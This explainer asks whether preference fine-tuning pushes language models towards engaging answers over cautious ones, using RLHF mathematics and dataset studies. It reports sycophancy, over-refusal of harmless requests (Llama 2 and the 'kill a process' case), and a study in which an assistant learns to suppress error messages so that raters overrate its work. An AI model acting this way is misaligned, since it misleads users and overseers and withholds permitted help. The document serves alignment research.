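# Does preference-based fine-tuning reward engaging answers over cautious ones in language models?

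## How models are trained on preferences, and what "engaging" and "cautious" mean

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns to produce answers that people, or other models standing in for people, judge better than alternatives. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF with the "reliable, warm, and engaging answers" that users now expect.

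When people compare answers, they respond to tone, length and confidence as well as accuracy, and perhaps to the pleasure of hearing that they are right. Critics of preference-based fine-tuning therefore suspect that it favours answers people enjoy over answers that give warnings, express doubt or decline a request. People have also long made the opposite complaint, that models refuse harmless requests and bury simple answers in caveats.

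A person might ask a chatbot whether to leave a secure job and put their savings into a café. An engaging reply might call the plan inspiring, praise the person's courage, predict that the neighbourhood will love the café and offer to brainstorm names. A cautious reply might advise keeping the job for now, point out that the sales forecast doesn't allow for a bad winter, and suggest a weekend stall as a trial. Does training on preferences push a model towards the engaging reply?

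### The training pipeline

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave only the name and the dates of the two terms.

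The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that, for InstructGPT, this step started from GPT-3 and used about 13,000 prompts.

Then the developer collects comparisons. The model produces several answers to one prompt, and a person picks the best or ranks them. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. Pairs of contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, so the data contains a good deal of disagreement. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that a winning answer is only better than the others shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. A comparison also provides no information about a quality that both answers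 share. If both replies about the café advise keeping the job, the rater's choice between them doesn't show what the rater thinks of that advice.

A reward model turns the comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model with a modified final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out one number. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired contests into ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

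P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Suppose the encouraging reply about the café scores 2 and the warning scores 1, so d is 1. The formula then predicts that raters will choose the encouraging reply in 73% of comparisons. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. The formula can also be used to estimate d from raters' choices. If 60 of 100 raters choose the encouraging reply, the best-fitting d is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. That number combines everything that influenced the raters, whether accuracy, kindness, length or flattery.

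In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Left alone, this process will find answers that score well for bad reasons, so developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting point. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, already contained such a penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as maximising

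average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ base policy).

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The base policy is the model's distribution over possible answers before preference-based fine-tuning. InstructGPT's base policy is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training pushes the model harder towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A developer can also apply pressure without further training by using best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

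OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, a model of the same size, about 85% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. But OpenAI evaluated the model mainly by the same kind of judgement it had used to train it, so the figure shows that the method produces answers raters prefer, but not whether raters chose the better answers.

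Two variants of this training matter for the later evidence. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but adjusts the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In AI feedback, a model compares the answers instead of a person. Lambert's *How RLHF works, part 2* (Interconnects, 2024) reported that most popular open datasets by then consisted of outputs rated by a model such as GPT-4. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the newest commercial models is unknown outside the companies.

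Preferences are also only one part of how modern models are trained. Developers now do a growing share of training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists questions behind the company's reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether "users like them". If one signal favors encouraging answers, another can counteract it, so the weight given to each signal matters as much as what it rewards.

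### Three sources of judgement

Feedback comes from people in quite different positions. Paid annotators follow written guidelines and usually judge answers to somebody else's prompt. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors passed a screening test, worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. An annotator in this position who reads the two replies about the café isn't risking their own savings or defending their own dream. But the guidelines also reflect the researchers' choices. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data, but told the same contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

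Other people rate answers to their own prompts. The largest public example is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a site where visitors type a question and vote between answers from two anonymous models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a research collection focused on controversial and value-laden conversations that participants started themselves. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether people should label answers to their own prompts at all, given the risk of sycophancy. Sycophancy means affirming a user's beliefs, actions or self-image when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else.

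Product users may not think of themselves as raters. A company logs a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers on the screen, or how much people use the product. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also counts it as implicit feedback when a user regenerates an answer, closes the tab or types something angry. Companies can train on these signals directly, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. They can also use the signals only to decide which version of a model to release, which is still a form of selection even if no reward model is trained on the data.

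These categories overlap. Paid crowdworkers created HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, by holding the conversations themselves. For the harmlessness half, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), they tried to get harmful answers from a model and then chose the more harmless of two. They wrote their own prompts, but their task was very different from seeking advice.

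### What counts as engaging

An engaging answer is one that people immediately rate highly, or that makes them continue the conversation or return later, regardless of how it affects them afterwards. Engagement can therefore be measured in at least four ways: whether people prefer the answer to another one, whether they react favourably to it, whether they send another message, and whether they come back another day.

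These measures can disagree. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a model to label traits in pairs of answers from Arena and checked which traits went with winning votes. Answers that ended with a follow-up question did slightly worse, at −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. An offer to brainstorm names for the café would plausibly keep the conversation going, but it may also make the answer less likely to win the vote. Conversation length is also hard to interpret, because a person may leave satisfied after a clear answer or send three more messages to sort out a muddled one.

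### Five forms of caution

A cautious answer hedges, abstains, refuses, disagrees with the user or recommends the lower-risk option. Studies often group several of these behaviors under one label, but a finding about one may not hold for another.

| Form | What the answer does | In the café case |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Answers, with qualifications or stated uncertainty | "It could work, though a lot depends on the rent and the passing trade." |
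| Abstaining | Gives no verdict, for lack of knowledge or to stay neutral | "I can't tell whether this café would survive." |
| Refusing | Declines the request itself | "I'm not able to help with financial decisions." |
| Disagreeing | Contradicts something the user believes | "Your sales forecast looks too high." |
| Recommending the lower-risk option | Takes a position, on the safer side | "Keep the job and try a weekend stall." |

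Training that reduces one form of caution can increase another. A model trained to sound confident could say "Keep the job" more often, because that advice is cautious but contains no hedge. A model trained to refuse less might start to discuss the café seriously and advise against it.

An answer can also be both engaging and cautious. In an example from Lambert, somebody panicking about a presentation asks a model for help, and the model can give much the same practical advice whether it replies curtly or with sympathy. A reply about the café could likewise admire the person's baking, take the ambition seriously and still recommend the stall, and people might well prefer it to cold encouragement. Which answer is sycophantic depends on what the user wants to hear. If the person writes that they are frightened and have nearly decided to stay in the job, the sycophantic answer is to tell them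 to stay. A test showing that a model is sycophantic therefore does not show that it is reckless.

The cautious answer is not always better. Opening the café might be a good bet for someone with a sound business plan and ample savings, and a model whose answer is always "keep the job" gives that person bad advice.

### Four claims inside the question

The suspicion that preference training rewards engaging answers over cautious ones contains four claims, and each needs its own kind of test.

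1. People prefer the less cautious answer. Votes and experiments with users bear on this.
2. Reward models learn that preference. Researchers can score pairs of answers that differ in caution and little else.
3. Optimisation amplifies it. This calls for the same model before and after training, or under weaker and stronger optimisation pressure.
4. The choices models recommend shift as a result. Here the test is what a model tells people to do in decisions like the one about the café, and whether training changed it.

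Any of these links can fail. Users may prefer encouragement, but a reward model trained on the judgments of contractors with strict guidelines may score the warning higher. Even if the reward model scores encouragement higher, the drift penalty or a separate safety signal may keep the language model from changing. Training might also make a model warmer and wordier without changing its advice. A released model that tells everyone to open the café is, by itself, weak evidence that preference training rewards encouragement, since the habit could come from pretraining.

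Shapira and colleagues make a similar distinction for sycophancy, between how raters' bias enters the reward and how optimising for that reward changes behaviour. They argue that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create one. They also describe the earlier evidence as mostly observational, so it was often unclear whether the reward, the algorithm or both together caused the increase in sycophancy.

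### The rival views

One rival view is that preference training makes models too cautious. The best-known example is Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 Meta model. When a user asked it how to "kill" (that is, stop) a Linux process, it declined on the ground that harming processes "or any other living being" is unethical. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and it could arise from the training data. *How RLHF works, part 2* explains that, for requests a model should turn down, developers build pairs in which the refusal is the chosen answer and the helpful reply is the rejected one. A reward model trained on many such pairs, and few in which the refusal is rejected, may give high scores to refusals of any request that sounds similar. The remedy is to add preference data in which the refusal is rejected on borderline but harmless prompts.

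Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, blames the Llama 2 episode on an overly cautious period of development, not on the algorithm, and adds that the complaint faded quickly. Ouyang and colleagues admitted that InstructGPT sometimes gave "long hedging answers to simple questions". When they told their models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the ones trained on preferences tended to give true but uninformative answers rather than confident falsehoods, and did this better than GPT-3. Lambert's lecture lists hedging and over-refusal, along with sycophancy, as signs that a model has been trained too hard against its reward. If that is right, heavy optimisation exaggerates whatever the reward favours, which could make a model more cautious or less.

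Another view is that whether fine-tuning favors engaging or cautious answers depends on whose feedback the developer uses. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extracted recurring differences between paired answers in seven datasets and estimated how each one changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. On Arena, refusing the user's request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, the strongest preference they found there. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. But the HH-RLHF crowdworkers did not favor caution in general, since expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly also lowered the win rate by 14 points.

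These figures are correlations, and the datasets differ in their prompts and instructions as well as their raters. Crowdworkers whose job was to provoke harmful answers saw a very different mix of requests than visitors to a public website did, so the contrast cannot show that one group is more cautious by temperament. Using a model as the rater may also change the result. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* found that humans favoured answers that supported their own stance and disliked it when models admitted their limits, while advanced models acting as raters put more weight on correctness and harmlessness. Developers commonly mix datasets from several of these sources, and Movva and colleagues warn that the mixture may encode contradictory signals, with a refusal preferred in one part of the training data and rejected in another.

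## Theory: when optimising for approval makes a behaviour more common

Suppose that raters slightly prefer encouraging answers and that a reward model has learned this preference. Shapira and colleagues derive mathematically how far training then moves the language model, taking sycophancy as their case. Most of their argument applies to any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, including a hedge, a refusal or a recommendation to keep the job. They first hold the reward fixed and work out how optimisation changes the model, and then trace the reward back to the raters.

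### Training as a reweighting of answers

For any one prompt, the training objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z.

Here β is the optimisation pressure. Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 2. An answer that the base policy never gives stays at zero probability, whatever its reward. Algorithms such as PPO only approximate this solution.

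To get from single answers to a behaviour, let g equal 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. Then

change in the behaviour's frequency = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance across the base policy's answers. It is positive if answers with the behaviour tend to carry larger weights, and in that case training makes the behaviour more common. The result is exact at any pressure. It also contains no term for whether the behaviour is good, so a useful warning and a piece of flattery follow the same rule.

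When the pressure is weak, the formula becomes simpler:

change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × mean reward gap.

Here p is how often the base policy shows the behaviour. The mean reward gap is the average score of answers that show it minus the average score of answers that don't. A positive gap makes the behaviour more common and a negative gap makes it rarer.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy is split evenly, and it shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If a model always corrects the false claim in a prompt, whatever the user seems to believe, it produces no agreeing answers that training could promote, so even a reward that strongly favours agreement would not change its answers to that prompt.

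### The café in numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the base policy encourages the person to open the café 40% of the time and otherwise recommends caution. Raters prefer the encouraging reply in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5 under the Bradley-Terry formula. For simplicity, we assume that all encouraging replies have the same score and all cautious replies share a lower one.

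Training then multiplies the odds of encouragement by e^(β × 0.5). The starting odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. At a pressure of β = 2, the multiplier is 2.7, so the odds rise to 1.8 and the model encourages the leap 64% of the time. At β = 6, the multiplier is 20 and the model encourages it 93% of the time. If raters instead prefer caution by the same margin, training divides the odds by these amounts.

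| Optimisation pressure | Encouraging replies if raters favour encouragement (gap +0.5) | Encouraging replies if raters favour caution (gap −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 40% | 40% |
| β = 2 | 64% | 20% |
| β = 6 | 93% | 3% |

A model trained this way does not settle at the raters' own split of 62 to 38. With enough pressure, a mild preference among raters becomes a near-uniform habit in the model. That habit could as easily be warning people off, if raters preferred that. The pressures of 2 and 6 are arbitrary, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The example therefore shows the direction and shape of the change but doesn't predict its size in a commercial model.

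A confident base policy also protects less against amplification as pressure increases, unless it is completely certain. Shapira and colleagues write that a confident base policy "effectively eliminates the amplification effect", which is right at weak pressure. But if the base policy encourages the leap only 1% of the time, the same gap raises the figure to 2.7% at a pressure of 2 and to 17% at a pressure of 6.

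Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, except that it depends on how answers rank and not on how far apart their scores are. If every encouraging reply outscores every cautious one, the best of four drafts is cautious only when all four are, which happens 13% of the time. Encouragement therefore rises from 40% to 87%, whether the score gap is 0.5 or 0.05. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, which weakens the effect.

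### From raters to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues explain where a gap comes from by looking at mixed pairs, which compare an answer that shows the behaviour with one that doesn't. Only these pairs can create a gap, since comparing two answers gives no information about a quality they share.

Their *mixed-pair bias statistic* starts with the share of raters who would choose the answer with the behaviour in each possible mixed pair. Each share is converted to log-odds, so that 50% becomes 0, 62% becomes 0.49 and 38% becomes −0.49. The log-odds are then averaged over the pairs, with more weight given to answers that the base policy produces more often. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, this average equals the mean reward gap.

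Real choices may not fit the formula. Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the statistic is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07, so the statistic gives the wrong sign for the gap. They also prove that the sign is right if the statistic is large enough relative to the reward model's average error. For instance, if every true and predicted share lies between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average, any statistic above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap.

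Training can make encouragement rarer even when most raters prefer it, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose four in five encouraging replies are sensible and beat a cautious reply 70% of the time, while the fifth tells the person to remortgage the house and wins only 2% of the time. Encouragement then wins 56% of all mixed comparisons. But if cautious replies score 0, the sensible encouragements score 0.85 and the reckless ones −3.89, so the average for encouragement is −0.10. Under very weak pressure, training would therefore make encouragement slightly rarer.

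Stronger pressure reverses this. At a pressure of 2, training nearly eliminates the reckless replies and makes the sensible ones much more common, so encouragement rises from 40% to 74%. The opposite reversal is also possible. In a case of the kind Shapira and colleagues describe, every encouraging reply might score 1, while nine in ten cautious replies score 0 and the tenth, an unusually good warning, scores 5. Encouragement still has the higher average score, and weak pressure makes it slightly more common. But at a pressure of 1, the excellent warnings become so much more common that encouragement falls from 40% to about 10%. Under heavy optimisation, the behaviour with the highest-scoring answers becomes more common, even if its average score is lower.

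A reward model can also learn to favour agreement from a dataset that looks balanced. This will happen if, for example, the dataset contains as many users who are keen on the café as users who are afraid of it, but raters favour whatever each user wants to hear.

### Testing the prediction on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favour agreement with a mistake. They used factual questions with an added wrong belief or challenge. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user doubts a model's first answer and asks whether the model is sure.

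For each prompt, the same model generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, under different instructions. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, the reward models scored the corrections higher, and correcting the user is a form of caution.

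The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Larger values of N produced more sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and fewer where it favoured correction. Because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers, the match between prediction and result partly follows from the mathematics. The prediction could still have failed, because the gap came from answers that other models were instructed to write, while best-of-N chose among the tested model's own uninstructed answers.

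A version of the tested model that was also trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version without it. This is compatible with the finding that most gaps favoured correction, because a few prompts with large gaps and a base policy split between the two answers can outweigh many prompts where behaviour barely changes. But the comparison covers the whole set of prompts, so it does not show which ones caused the increase.

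The main weakness is that the agreeing answers may also have differed in style. Shapira and colleagues instructed the model not to acknowledge in these answers that the user could be wrong, which may have made them sound more assured and encouraging. They acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to assertiveness or a lack of hedging, and they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. This matters a good deal when comparing engaging and cautious answers, because a preference for confidence would need a different remedy from a preference for agreement.

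### A penalty for agreement

The same mathematics suggests a correction. Shapira and colleagues look for the model that stays as close as possible to the ordinary result of training while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the base policy did. The solution is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer on prompts that contain a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ, with λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀).

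Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among the correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, λ is zero, because training is already reducing agreement. In the simplified café example, λ is 0.5, equal to the gap, and encouragement stays at 40% whatever the pressure. The example only illustrates the arithmetic, since the penalty is meant for prompts where the user is wrong, and opening a café may be a good idea.

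A developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement and would also need to know which beliefs are false. Detecting agreement is difficult because an answer can endorse a view through what it leaves out, and a model may learn during training to agree in ways the detector misses. Knowing which beliefs are false is even harder for advice, where nobody knows in advance whether the café will survive. Penalising all agreement would avoid this second problem, but it would also punish models for agreeing with people who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Their penalty also only holds agreement at the base policy's level, which may already be too high.

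### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters who don't prefer flattery can still reward the wrong behaviour if they see only part of what the model did. For example, a ChatGPT user may click thumbs-up on an answer without seeing the web pages that the model read to produce it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who infer what happened from the part they can see, and then judge the outcome they inferred. Training on their feedback favours the behaviour that looks best to them.

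In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has to install graphics software, and the rater sees only a log of its work. The installation sometimes fails, and the assistant can either let the error message appear or run a command that suppresses it. An error in the log proves that the installation failed, but a log without one could mean either that the assistant hid a failure or that it never attempted the installation and left the computer unchanged. A trusting rater assumes the harmless explanation, that the assistant never attempted it, and scores the clean log higher than one with an error, so training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

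Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The model leads the rater to overestimate its results more than the truly best behaviour would, which makes it look better.

The second failure they describe, *overjustification*, comes from suspicious raters. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can choose to print a long record of it, which the rater finds tedious. A rater who suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job will still prefer the long record. Training then teaches the assistant to print it every time. The rater no longer underestimates the assistant, but the result is worse than a quiet success. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

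They prove that, in their setting, if what looks best to the rater differs from what is best, and what the rater sees follows predictably from what happened, then a model that maximises the rater's approval must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result extends to DPO.

The examples concern software, but advice has close parallels. A model that looked up the street's rents and left out the discouraging ones would be inflating its answer about the café. A model that added unnecessary sources and caveats to a clear recommendation to prove its diligence would be overjustifying it. Which behaviour training produces depends on what raters assume about things an answer doesn't mention, so the raters' limited view can lead to too little visible caution or too much.

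Knowing what the raters believe helps to some extent. In four simulated cases where standard training failed, a method that correctly modelled the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain the information needed to rule out hiding errors, and more feedback of the same kind wouldn't have supplied it. The simulated raters also weigh up expected outcomes consistently, which real people don't. Collecting feedback after the outcome is known would give raters more information but would mean waiting longer.

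### Optimising too hard

Shapira and colleagues assume that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly. Real reward models also make errors, and training reinforces answers that score well because of them. Beyond a certain point, the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls, which researchers call *reward over-optimisation*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. Then they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and scored its answers with the gold model.

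The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under best-of-N followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks when d reaches a/(2b), and beyond a/b the answers are worse than those of the untrained model. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a logarithm in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. The drift penalty worked no better in these experiments than stopping the training early.

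This failure and the one that Shapira and colleagues describe need different fixes. In Gao's experiments, the small reward model mispredicted the gold model's scores, so more data helped. In the café example, the reward model already matches the raters' 62% preference, and more votes from similar raters would only confirm it. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out the mismatch between what labellers choose and what people want.

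Over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. The newest work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

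√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve fitted closely under best-of-N and under the exponential reweighting described above. The returns diminish quickly, because 500 times as many comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%. A developer who keeps increasing the pressure without far more data will soon be optimising errors.

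Those errors can favour any style. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Over-optimising for those scores rewards answers that sound cautious, whether or not their advice is more careful. Such errors can also be hard to find before optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two common answers and a third that the base policy produces only 2% of the time, which is the least acceptable but has the highest reward. The reward still tracks quality reasonably well across the base policy's usual output, so a check on typical answers would miss the problem, but strong optimisation makes the rare answer more likely.

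### Measuring the gap

None of this mathematics determines whether the gap is positive or negative. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating models, gives the same interpretation of Shapira and colleagues' paper: the direction of the shift depends on bias in the comparison data, and the paper doesn't establish that RLHF always increases sycophancy.

The human data suggest a modest lean towards agreement that varies by dataset. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a model to grade how far answers validated a user's claim. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Ties were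 the most common result in all three. If we leave out the ties and assume the answers were otherwise equal, these margins correspond to reward gaps of roughly 0.35, 0.36 and 0.10, all smaller than the 0.5 in the café example.

An average over all claims is a poor measure of sycophancy, though, because users are often right. On valid factual claims, the lean towards validation was positive in all three datasets. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is a fault, it was 23.4 points on Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred disagreement.

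Shapira and colleagues conjecture that one cause of such differences is whether raters wrote the prompts themselves. A rater who wrote a prompt containing a mistake may believe the mistake, and will then tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. They predict, but did not test, that feedback from people who rate answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic reward models and language models than feedback from independent raters. The large margin on Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, is consistent with this conjecture. But HH-RLHF crowdworkers also wrote their own prompts, and their margin on the same kind of claim was much smaller. A proper test would have both the prompt writers and strangers rate the same answers to the same prompts.

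Bhattacharjee and colleagues also observed a small bias growing under optimisation. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with another model as the judge. The judge's instructions either emphasised a value such as supportiveness or favoured its opposite. The gap between the two groups of trained models in how often they agreed inappropriately grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000 steps (39.9% and 36.9%). The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce sycophancy, so the size of the difference isn't typical. For 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

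These measurements cover only agreement and disagreement, so other forms of caution need to be measured separately. Raters may punish a refusal, tolerate a hedge and welcome a firm recommendation to keep the job, in which case the three gaps would differ in size and possibly in sign. To predict how training affects hedging, a researcher would need to measure the gap for hedges with the kind of rater the developer uses. The researcher would also need to know how often the base policy hedges, because the same gap can change that rate greatly if the policy hedges about half the time, but barely change it if the policy almost always or almost never hedges.

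## What people prefer: comparison data and experiments with users

Researchers can estimate some of these gaps from public comparison datasets. Movva and colleagues did so for seven datasets, and because they didn't decide beforehand which traits to look for, their results cover several forms of caution. Such data can't show why an answer won, so other researchers have randomly assigned people to an agreeable chatbot or a less agreeable one and asked what they thought of it.

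### Extracting preferences from comparisons

Studies of preference data usually begin with a suspected trait, such as politeness, and check whether raters favour it. Movva and colleagues instead began with the answers. They converted both answers in each comparison into embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which apply to a typical pair.

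A language model read five pairs of answers in which a feature was especially strong and described the difference, such as "refuses user's request". Another model used that description to label 300 more pairs, and the researchers kept the description only if the labels matched the feature's values. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred over another answer of the same length.

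The effects are easier to understand as win rates. A loss of 31 points means that, excluding ties, the answer with the feature wins about 34 or 35 comparisons in 100, which is a reward gap of about −0.64 under the Bradley-Terry formula. A loss of 14 points means it wins 43 in 100, a gap of −0.28.

Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset wrote down why they chose an answer, which allowed a check on the method. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in that comparison, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

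PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values, but they produced the answers differently, so they can measure different preferences. PRISM used answers from 21 models, some of which discussed abortion or religion while others declined, so its comparisons show what people think of models declining. Community Alignment prompted a single model to write four answers with diverse values. Nearly all of those answers engage with the question but recommend different things, so the dataset is better suited to measuring which recommendations people prefer.

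### Hedging, criticism and unusual suggestions

The table gives the effects most directly related to caution. Where an original feature describes the less cautious answer, the sign is reversed, so every number shows how the more cautious answer fared.

| Form of caution | Dataset | What the more cautious answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
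| Hedging | Reddit | Qualifies its answer | −8 |
| Hedging | Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 |
| Hedging | PRISM | Stays neutral instead of asserting definite opinions | +8 |
| Abstaining | PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Refusing | Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Refusing | HH-RLHF | Refuses a violent or illegal request | +14 |
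| Criticising a plan | Community Alignment | Includes criticism instead of only optimism | −12 |
| Recommending the safer option | Community Alignment | Avoids off-the-beaten-path suggestions | +7 |

PRISM shows why hedging and abstaining need to be measured separately. Its annotators disliked definite opinions on contentious topics, but they disliked it even more when a model wouldn't express an opinion. They preferred answers that engaged with the subject in a neutral tone. A developer who saw only the 14-point penalty for abstaining might wrongly conclude that they wanted bolder answers.

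Community Alignment separates the tone of advice from its content. Answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism gained 12 points, which is close to what critics of preference training fear. But the same annotators preferred conventional recommendations to unusual ones, a 7-point effect. A model trained on these judgements might learn to praise people's plans while steering them towards familiar choices. The preference for conventional recommendations is only a rough guide to how people feel about risk, because an unusual choice, such as an obscure restaurant, isn't necessarily dangerous. Annotators from different countries also differed significantly in how much they liked answers that promoted "traditional, cautious, authority-respecting choices", and in how much they liked advice to prepare gradually before acting.

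To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same set of features in 10,000 comparisons from each. Several features made an answer more likely to be preferred in some datasets and less likely in others. Criticism that emphasised harms and negative consequences helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment, and flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF.

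The Reddit result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do. Reddit comments were upvoted by the whole community, most of whom had no stake in the question, while Community Alignment's annotators judged replies to conversations they had started themselves. An onlooker may like a blunt warning that the person receiving it would resent. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, including who wrote the answers. Reddit's voters also favoured anecdotes and encouragement over practical guidance by 10 points.

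Raters in every dataset preferred direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. The preference for directness puts evasive answers at a disadvantage, whether or not raters object to caution itself. It also suggests that an answer that firmly recommends the safer option could do well.

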